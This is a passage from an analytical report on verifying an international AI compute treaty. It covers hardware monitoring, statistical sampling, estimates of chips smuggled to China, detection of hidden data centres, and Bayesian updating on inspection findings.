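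Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers. A tap on each chip would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Taps between servers are easier to add but reveal less. Either kind of tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a data centre ran only its declared work.

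A simpler option is to restrict the network instead of measuring it. Large training runs require chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods and think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

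### Hashed records and repeated work

To check what a data centre computed, inspectors need records that the party can't rewrite later. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The checking would go as follows:

1. Equipment at the data centre hashes the traffic as it passes, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.
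2. The party stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random, and the party supplies the data behind them.
4. Trusted computers confirm that the data match the hashes, then repeat the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the last step in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The data centre would report whether the work followed the rules without showing the data to either side.

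Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed the hashing equipment in some detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals, so each could check the device without trusting the other's processors. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

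So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built hardware that does part of the task at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, natural variation in AI outputs could conceal about 40 million bits per second leaving a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs more exactly reproducible would reduce the amount of data that could be hidden this way. The design also assumes that the building has no other connection to the outside, which inspectors would have to confirm in person.

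Repeating the work to check it can also produce errors. The same program can give slightly different results on different chips, so the check has to tolerate small differences without letting large ones through. A party might also fabricate records of work it never did. Researchers have proposed tests for fabricated records, but Baker and colleagues found only limited experiments on those tests.

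### Security features on the chip

A chip that reported its work accurately would make most of the other equipment unnecessary. Two existing features could help. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. A chip with both could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data it had used.

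However, inspectors would be relying on hardware that the other side owns and may have designed. Baker and colleagues are sceptical of current chips' security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

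### How soon the tools could be ready

The three main reports agree that people could start work well before the devices are ready, but disagree about how much to trust each tool.

| Tool | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and staff | Available soonest; reliability unclear | Quick to set up; too unreliable to carry an agreement alone | Inspections possible at once; interviews and whistleblowing probably effective |
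| Devices outside the chip | Can be added to existing chips; technical problems unsolved | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Existing security features on chips | Probably breakable | Could cover an important share of chips quickly | May not withstand a determined state |
| New security features on chips | Could mean replacing millions of chips | Several years | Need better protection against tampering |

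Harack and colleagues judge that rules for computing in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think most tools need years of research, but argue that governments can make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. That is plausible for counting chips but less convincing for a cap on training, because confirming compliance would require access to the code and data, which states most want to withhold.

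The reports also differ over small sites. Baker and colleagues consider only clusters of thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too.

The five years of serious effort have probably not begun. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. No government has tried any of these tools on a rival's data centres. The closest precedents involve friendly organisations, such as a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore depend at first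 on registers, inspectors, staff and intelligence agencies. Violations would probably be harder to detect in its early years than later, especially violations of a cap on training.

### What random sampling can catch

Inspectors could not afford to repeat all of a party's computing, so they would check a random share of it. Suppose they check a share *s* of the records, and *k* of the records belong to a violation. Each of those escapes selection with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is

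1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If inspectors check 1% of the records and 300 are violating, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share checked | 30 violating records | 300 violating records | 3,000 violating records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors are much more likely to catch a training run if each record covers less work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours at half of full speed, which is typical. If each record covers 1,000 H100-hours, the run fills 560 records, and a 1% sample has a 99.6% chance of catching it. If each record covers 50,000 H100-hours, the run fills only 11, and the chance falls to 10%. Inspectors repeat 1% of the work in both cases, which would occupy about 10,000 trusted chips full-time for a party with 1 million H100s in constant use.

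These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The records must be complete, because sampling cannot find a violation that left no record, so inspectors also need the hashes and the estimates of total computing. The party must be unable to predict which records inspectors will choose. The checks must also detect every violating record sampled. If they detected only half, the 95% would fall to 78%.

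The checks must also be independent, which is probably the weakest assumption. If there is a 20% chance that the party has found a flaw that lets all its false records pass, the detection probability falls from 95% to 76%, and extra sampling cannot raise it above 80%.

False alarms impose another limit. Suppose a party has 1 million records and inspectors check 10,000 of them, with an error rate of one in 10,000. An honest party would fail at least one check 63% of the time. Waiting for three failures before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to 8%, but inspectors would catch only about 76% of parties with 300 violating records.

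In the earlier example, the authority had a 62.5% chance of announcing what inspectors discovered. If the same were true here, a 95% chance of discovery would mean a 59% chance of a public finding.

### A detection goal for compute

The IAEA defines its inspection goals by a quantity of nuclear material, the time within which inspectors should notice that it is missing, and the probability that they will. For plutonium, the quantity is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb after losses in manufacture, and the time is one month if the plutonium has been separated from spent fuel. A similar goal for the reference case might be to detect the removal of 50,000 H100e from monitored sites within three months, with 90% probability.

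The required probability of detection should be based on the parties' incentives. A 90% chance is more than enough to deter a state that an 80% chance would deter, and it is unnecessarily expensive if 20% would be enough.

The right time limit for detecting violations depends on which AI systems the parties fear. The IAEA's time limits reflect how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon. 50,000 H100s running at half speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours, one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 days and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 months. Detection within three months would be soon enough to stop only the last of these.

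The quantity is the hardest part of nuclear safeguards to copy. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, about 200 H100e could do after five years what 50,000 could do at the start. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 200 missing chips in a register of 2 million, inspectors would have to check about 30,000. If 1% of the register were wrong for innocent reasons, they would also have to distinguish the 200 missing chips from about 20,000 errors.

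## Estimating how much compute could be hidden

Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would miss an undeclared one, which makes undeclared compute the largest unknown in a forecast of compliance. The forecaster has to estimate how many chips a party could keep out of the register and how likely other governments would be to find them. In the reference case, each party may keep 50,000 H100e outside monitored sites, so the forecast depends on whether anyone would notice 80,000, or half a million.

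### How many chips analysts can locate today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three sub-problems. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work.) The parties to an agreement have to:

- stop monitored sites from doing forbidden work;
- make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site;
- find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

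According to the paper, enforcement would probably fail first at finding undeclared chips. If chip tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that matter. If monitoring failed at a declared site, inspectors could cut its power, but they couldn't do that to a data centre they hadn't found. Yet the eight proposals it compares put more effort into controlling declared sites than into finding undeclared ones. The analysis is purely technical and assumes that governments would carry out the other controls properly, so a real agreement might fail at those controls too.

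The research group Epoch AI has found the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these as well, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. (They count chips, but the total is probably in H100e, since it is close to the world stock implied by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling.)

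The 15% greatly understates what governments could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and had no power to inspect anything. The 78% is a better starting point, because an inspector who knows who owns a chip can ask where it is. But this helps much less if the owner's government is hiding the chip. The upper bound of a million H100e is also 20 times the reference case's limit, so it does little to reassure anyone trying to enforce that limit.

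### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

Large data centres have cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size. Smaller ones resemble ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten reach these judgements:

| Size of site | Approximate power use | If nobody is hiding it | If a state is hiding it | Data centres worldwide at or above this size |
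|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but possible | – |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | No distinctive exterior | No distinctive exterior | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The threshold of 10,000 H100e comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses in four attempts are consistent with a true detection rate for small sites of up to 53%. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in public research.

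An undeclared site of 80,000 H100e is in the range where the paper cannot rule out successful concealment. That finding is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance that the site stays hidden, so the forecaster has to choose a probability on other grounds.

Hiding the chips in several places would make each site harder to find but give searchers more chances. Suppose searchers had a 60% chance of finding a single site of 80,000 H100e, or a 20% chance of finding each of eight sites of 10,000. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding at least one of the eight would be 83%. Finding one small site would give inspectors reason to keep looking, though it would not prove a breach of the reference case's limit.

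### Underwater and widely scattered sites

Critics of compute agreements sometimes say that a state could evade them in more unusual ways. Two recent studies suggest that these methods would be difficult, though neither rules them out.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. It would need 150–200 MW, while the new Chinese offshore facility near Shanghai, which is not fully submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Power and cooling look manageable. Repairs are a much bigger problem because large training runs need constant attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every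 half hour.

Teague and colleagues conclude that other countries would be much more likely to detect such a site while it was being built or repaired than while it was running. Satellites can watch the shipyards and the world's roughly 60 submarine cable-laying ships. While the site was running, its heat would probably be undetectable from space, and listening devices might pick up a noise without identifying its source. Overall, they judge that a state could hide compute more easily on land.

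Timing matters for land sites too, because construction is usually conspicuous. Suppose searchers have a 40% chance of noticing a site during a two-year build and a 2% chance in each later year. Over ten years, their chance of finding it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.98⁸, or 49%. This is close to the reference case's 50%, but most of it comes in the first two years. If the party had finished the site before the agreement began, the chance over the same ten years would be only 18%. A forecaster should therefore closely track what each side builds during negotiations.

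The other possibility is to train one model on many small clusters, each below the size that a party must declare. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's draft treaty banned this but would have struggled to enforce the ban. It proposes limiting the memory in an undeclared cluster as well as its processing power. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the operation would stay secret.

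That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on very small probabilities that nobody has measured. With 20,000 sites, a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure at each gives an 86% chance that at least one is exposed. A one-in-100,000 chance at each gives only 18%. MIRI announced its results before publishing the full report, and they come from a simulator that extrapolates beyond the largest experiments so far. Ordinary consumer devices are less of a concern. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could assemble secretly.

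### Measuring the chips smuggled to China

American export controls are the only existing restriction on compute that people have secretly evaded on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought compute equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, and the top of the range would be more than half. Anyone estimating hidden compute under a treaty would face the same difficulties as Epoch AI did.

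The estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, a gap equivalent to 111,000 H100e. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

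Epoch AI then allows for smuggling that nobody noticed. It assumes that about 25% has come to light, but 282,000 divided by 25% is 1.13 million, more than twice its published median of 530,000 for this method. The main reason is that it discounts the allegations first. It counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. Using the middle of each range gives roughly the following:

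| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| All allegations | 282,000 |
| After discounting the two largest cases | 191,000 |
| After allowing for inaccurate reports | 153,000 |
| After dividing by a detection rate of 24.5% | 620,000 |

The remaining difference probably arises because Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each uncertain quantity at random many times. When the quantities have lopsided distributions, the median of the simulated results can differ from the result calculated from midpoints.

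The report also gives two different 90% intervals for the detection rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note, and doesn't explain why. The medians are almost identical, so the central estimate is hardly affected. Dividing the discounted 153,000 by the detection rate gives a low-end smuggling estimate of 191,000 at 80% or 255,000 at 60%. Both intervals start at 10%, so the high-end estimate is about 1.5 million either way. With either interval, the detection rate is the main source of uncertainty, and it isn't based on smuggling. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25% and 33%.

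A separate estimate starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between 204 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval for the first method, based on diverted chips, is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

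Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range if the two methods make unrelated errors, but these methods probably share some errors, since both depend on investigative journalists and may count some of the same chips. The published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

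Two earlier estimates are lower, though all the ranges overlap. One, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024. The other, by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends it to 2025.

| Estimate (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
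| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Over the two years combined, Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is about 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100e is 47% higher because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest models. If a treaty set its limit in H100e, inspectors would likewise need to know which chips were missing as well as how many.

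The three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers. All three also rely on overlapping news reports. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets whose reporting implied that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. One of its examples, a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, is also on Epoch AI's list.

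### What smuggling can and cannot tell a treaty forecaster

Evading export controls is a poor model for breaking a treaty. China never agreed to the American controls, and selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to stop undeclared purchases and would risk its reputation if it failed. Sellers on the open market also have to advertise, which is how reporters found them. These differences suggest that a treaty would reduce undeclared purchases and make the remaining ones harder to detect.

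A government that decided to cheat could do much more than private smugglers. It could divert chips made in its own factories, which the smuggling estimates leave out, and use its security services to protect the secret. But the other party would be looking for a few large state projects instead of many small traders, and would have inspectors in the country.

Smuggled chips are also not necessarily hidden. Many may be running in ordinary Chinese data centres, whose owners could declare them if the government offered an amnesty. In the reference case, China would need to bring more than 92% of a stock of 660,000 smuggled H100e into monitored sites to get below 50,000, or 97% of a stock of 1.6 million. China could miss that target in good faith, as Kokotajlo warned, so a large stock of smuggled chips should raise the forecast probability of technical breaches more than that of deliberate ones.

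The 25% detection rate can't be used directly as the reference case's *d* either, because it is the share of smuggled compute discovered by the time Epoch AI wrote, some of it years after shipment, while *d* covers a full ten years. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments, so the chance of eventually discovering a long-running operation could be well above 25%.

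### What a covert project could do with the missing chips

Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly through paperwork. Astral Codex Ten explains that investigators would trace the chips outside giant data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. 80,000 Hours puts the share of AI-relevant compute in large, declarable data centres at about 99%. That share does not show that a government trying to hide chips would fail, because it only describes where the chips are.

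Smuggled chips are the obvious weakness in this method, since the manufacturer's records don't show where they ended up. The world had 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so investigators could have missed only about 300,000 and still accounted for 98.5%. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is right, they would have had to find more than half of the smuggled chips, even if they had found every other chip in the world. Reaching 98.5% should become easier as the total grows. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be only 0.3% of that.

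A fixed limit becomes harder to enforce for the same reason. If one party held half of the 200 million, inspectors would have to account for 99.95% of its chips to be sure no more than 50,000 were hidden.

Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate comes from a passage quoted by a reader in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the 2029 total, and one of the authors replied that this figure does not allow for later detection. The 98.5% therefore seems close to the project's pessimistic case, not its central one.

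The plan does not depend on finding every chip. It depends on a covert project being too slow to matter. The follow-up post estimates that an intelligence explosion takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Suppose the open projects use 100 million H100e for AI research and could produce an intelligence explosion in a year if the rules allowed it. Extending the estimate to much smaller projects gives:

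| Hidden compute | Share of 200 million | Time a covert project would need |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e (the covert project in Plan A's scenario) | 0.25% | 62 years (18–120) |
| 1.5 million H100e (the supplement's median) | 0.75% | 26 years (10–44) |
| 3 million H100e (everything not located) | 1.5% | 15 years (7–24) |

These times fit the project's claim, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a covert project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The times are probably too long, because they don't account for what the covert project could learn from others. It could steal a finished model or copy the abilities of a public one by training on its answers. It could also adopt better algorithms as they became known, which is one reason Plan A restricts algorithms and lets compute grow. A reader of the follow-up post asked what would stop a covert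 project from developing the forbidden algorithms itself. The plan wouldn't fully prevent this, since inspectors can't check research at a site they don't know about.

The authors write that team members had different intuitions about covert projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could improve the analysis a good deal. They do not know how early governments could tell whether they had made model theft impossible, or how to limit what a covert project would gain by copying public models. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* nevertheless ranks covert projects as a lesser danger than the collapse of the deal.

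That ranking is reasonable for Plan A, but it would not hold under a stricter agreement. A covert project matters less when monitored projects stay far ahead of it. A ban like the one in MIRI's draft would leave no legal project ahead, and 500,000 H100e running at half speed could pass the draft's training limit in a little over an hour. A forecast about hidden compute should therefore specify both the amount that would break the agreement's rules and the amount that would matter under that agreement.

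### How long past weapons programmes stayed hidden

Earlier secret weapons programmes give a rough idea of how long a state could hide a large project. The dates below are approximate, and "discovery" means the point when outsiders understood what the programme was.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (the expanded programme) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A senior scientist defected |
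| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspectors gained wide access after Iraq lost a war |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2001 | 2002 | 1 | An exile group announced it |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building |

Four discoveries in a total of 32 hidden years give a rate of 12.5% a year, or a 74% chance of discovery within ten years. This rate is almost certainly too high, because the table cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered. Adding one programme that stayed hidden for 30 years would lower the rate to 6.5% a year and the ten-year chance to 49%, very close to the reference case. Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain hidden, so the correction should probably be modest, but with only four cases even a modest correction changes the estimate a lot.

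The estimate also depends on the starting date. Iran began working on enrichment in about 1985, long before it started building at Natanz. If we count from then, the programme stayed hidden for 17 years, and the chance of discovery within ten years across the four cases falls from 74% to 58%. For a compute agreement, we could similarly count from the day a government diverts its first chips or from the day it starts building a facility to house them.

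Public findings often came even later. Britain and the United States learned the scale of the Soviet programme from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik but at first raised it with Moscow in private, and Yeltsin admitted to it three years later. Israel bombed Al Kibar in September 2007, the United States published its evidence the following April, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. A forecasting question that depended on the IAEA's conclusion would have resolved about four years after intelligence agencies knew the answer.

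It is hard to say whether a data centre would stay hidden for longer than these programmes did. A site with 80,000 H100e uses far more electricity than a biological weapons laboratory, and its chips come from a handful of manufacturers. But Iraq and Syria had to build for years before their facilities could contribute to a weapon, while a hidden data centre is useful as soon as it is running. Discovering it after six years, as happened with Al Kibar, would probably be too late to prevent what the violator wanted to do with it.

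### Combining several ways of finding a site

Governments would search for hidden compute in several ways at once. If the methods are independent and method *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of finding the site, all of them fail with probability ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over ten years satellites have a 30% chance of finding a site of 80,000 H100e, chip and sales records 25%, defectors and whistleblowers 20%, and intercepted communications 15%. The combined chance of finding it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 64%, although no single method exceeds 30%.

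Real methods share blind spots. A site that a state finished before the agreement, filled with chips that were never in any foreign company's records and staffed with a few trusted people, might defeat all four. Let *b* be the chance that the site is one that no method can find. If each method keeps the same overall success rate, it must do better against the other sites, with a chance of *pᵢ*/(1 − *b*). The combined chance becomes

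(1 − *b*) × [1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*/(1 − *b*))]

| Chance that no method can find the site | Combined chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 46% |

If all the detection methods share a blind spot, and a hidden data centre has probability *b* of falling in it, the chance of detection cannot exceed 1 − *b*. Adding methods raises this limit only if one of them covers the blind spot. A forecaster who has listed ten ways of detecting a data centre should therefore spend more time on what would defeat all ten than on refining the estimate for each. Sites that existed before the agreement deserve particular attention because they don't have to be built under it, and detection is easiest during construction.

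Detection methods can also make each other more effective, which the formula for independent methods ignores. American analysts had seen the building at Al Kibar on satellite images but could not tell what it was until they had photographs of the inside. Either source alone might not have been enough. An engineer could similarly tell satellite analysts which of a thousand similar buildings to examine, so protecting whistleblowers in a treaty may help expose more violations than whistleblowers could prove by themselves.

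Discovery still has to lead to a public finding. If the authority has a 62.5% chance of announcing what it knows, as in the earlier example, the chances of discovery in the table give a *d* of 29% to 40%. The reference case's 50% would be too optimistic for a violation that uses only undeclared sites, though inspectors might do far better than 50% against cheating inside declared sites.

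## Revising a forecast when inspections find something or nothing

Once an agreement is in force, inspectors and intelligence agencies start to produce evidence, and a forecaster has to decide how far each accusation or quiet year should change the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The reference case starts with a 20% chance of a violation over ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. It assumes that authorities publicly find 50% of violators in violation and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant parties. A finding is therefore 10 times as likely for a violator as for a compliant party. This likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. Among 1,000 parties, for example, authorities would accuse 100 of the 200 violators and 40 of the 800 compliant parties, so 100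 of the 140 accused parties would be violators.

If the ten years pass without a finding, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is the chance of a finding against a violator and *f* the chance of one against a compliant party. That is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and it lowers the probability from 20% to about 12%. (Of the 860 parties with no finding against them, 100 are violators.) The result depends heavily on *d*:

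| Chance of finding a violation | Probability of a violation after ten years of silence | Probability after a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 70% | 7% | 78% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

Finding no violation is therefore informative only in proportion to *d*, the probability of detecting one that exists. When violations are unlikely and false findings are rare, finding nothing lowers the forecast probability of a violation by roughly the fraction *d*, so 50% detection cuts it about in half and 10% detection cuts it by about a tenth. If a party has shut inspectors out and intelligence agencies can't see into its data centres, a decade without a finding is hardly evidence of compliance.

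Finding nothing is also stronger evidence against some violations than others. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance that the party hides half a million H100e, which authorities would find 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that it hides 80,000, which they would find 20% of the time. Ten years without a finding lower the total to the same 11.6%, but the smaller violation now accounts for 9.3 points of that. If 30% of violations were undetectable by any method, finding nothing would still leave the forecast at 7%, even if inspections were certain to detect the rest.

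A few years without a finding are very weak evidence of compliance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the party cheated from the first day, and the chance of a finding is the same every year. Three years without a finding would lower the 20% only to 17%.

The forecasts that could follow an inspection, weighted by how likely each is, must also average out to the forecast made before it. In the reference case, a 14% chance of ending at 71% and an 86% chance of ending at 12% average out to about 20%, the original forecast. If finding something would raise the forecast, finding nothing has to lower it, at least slightly, so an analyst who would grow more suspicious either way has made a mistake.

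### When a check fails

Most of the evidence from AI data centres would be weaker than a public finding. A record might not match its hash, or a chip might be missing from its rack. Cheating could be the cause, but so could faulty equipment or a mistyped serial number.

Inspectors can often rule out random faults by repeating the work. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At those rates, a million chips would have roughly 9 to 260 errors a year, and inspectors who repeated 1% of the work would encounter at most two or three. A random error is very unlikely to recur on a second run, but discrepancies caused by software bugs, wrong paperwork or cheating do recur.

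Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually when findings remain ambiguous. The inspecting side would ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or its staff more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Each step gives the forecaster another likelihood ratio. The invented example below follows 1,000 failed checks. Repeating the check explains 90% of the faults, and the party's records then explain 90% of the clerical errors, but cheaters use false records to explain away 20% of their cases.

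| Cause | Failed checks | Unexplained after a repeat | Unexplained after the party supplies records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 700 | 70 | 70 |
| Clerical error | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Cheating | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Share caused by cheating | 5% | 14% | 30% |

Even at the end, 70% of the unexplained failures are innocent. A government would soon wreck the agreement if it treated them all as deliberate, but excusing them all would show the other side that it could disguise cheating as malfunction. Baker and colleagues mention partial penalties as a way to deter a party from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

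Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of cheating is enough for a government to act on. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the number of inspections each side proposed reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how many checks inspectors make. Suppose a party has 200 declared sites, inspectors check each one every week, and one check in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason. That makes 10,400 checks a year, so an honest party would have about 10 false alarms a year and more than 100 over the decade. If the party were cheating at one site, and each check there had a 5% chance of detecting it, the party would average 13 alarms a year. A year with 13 alarms would raise a 20% forecast of cheating only to about 25%, because honest parties often have that many too.

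The location of the alarms is much better evidence. An honest party would have three or more alarms at the same site in 0.4% of years, and the cheating party would have them in about 49%. A cluster like that has a likelihood ratio above 100 and raises the forecast probability of cheating from 20% to 97%.

But that calculation assumes innocent failures are independent. If one site in 1,000 had a broken sensor that failed every check, the ratio would fall to about 3 and the forecast to 44%. Inspectors would learn far more by replacing the sensor than by running another year of checks with the old one.

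Inspectors may prove that somebody cheated without knowing whether it was the cloud company that owns the chips, a customer who rents them, or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and governments to report any violations they discover. A government should notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report one could indicate that it was involved. But innocent governments may also miss violations. If they would miss half, a failure to report only doubles the odds that the government was involved.

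### How American intelligence misjudged Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found no biological weapons, no large chemical stockpile and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme since 1991. The president appointed the WMD Commission to explain the error, and its *Case Study* is the main official account.

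The Commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, obstructed inspectors and, before the 1991 Gulf War, hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had realised. A high starting probability was reasonable, but over time analysts came to presume that Iraq had the weapons and to demand proof that it did not.

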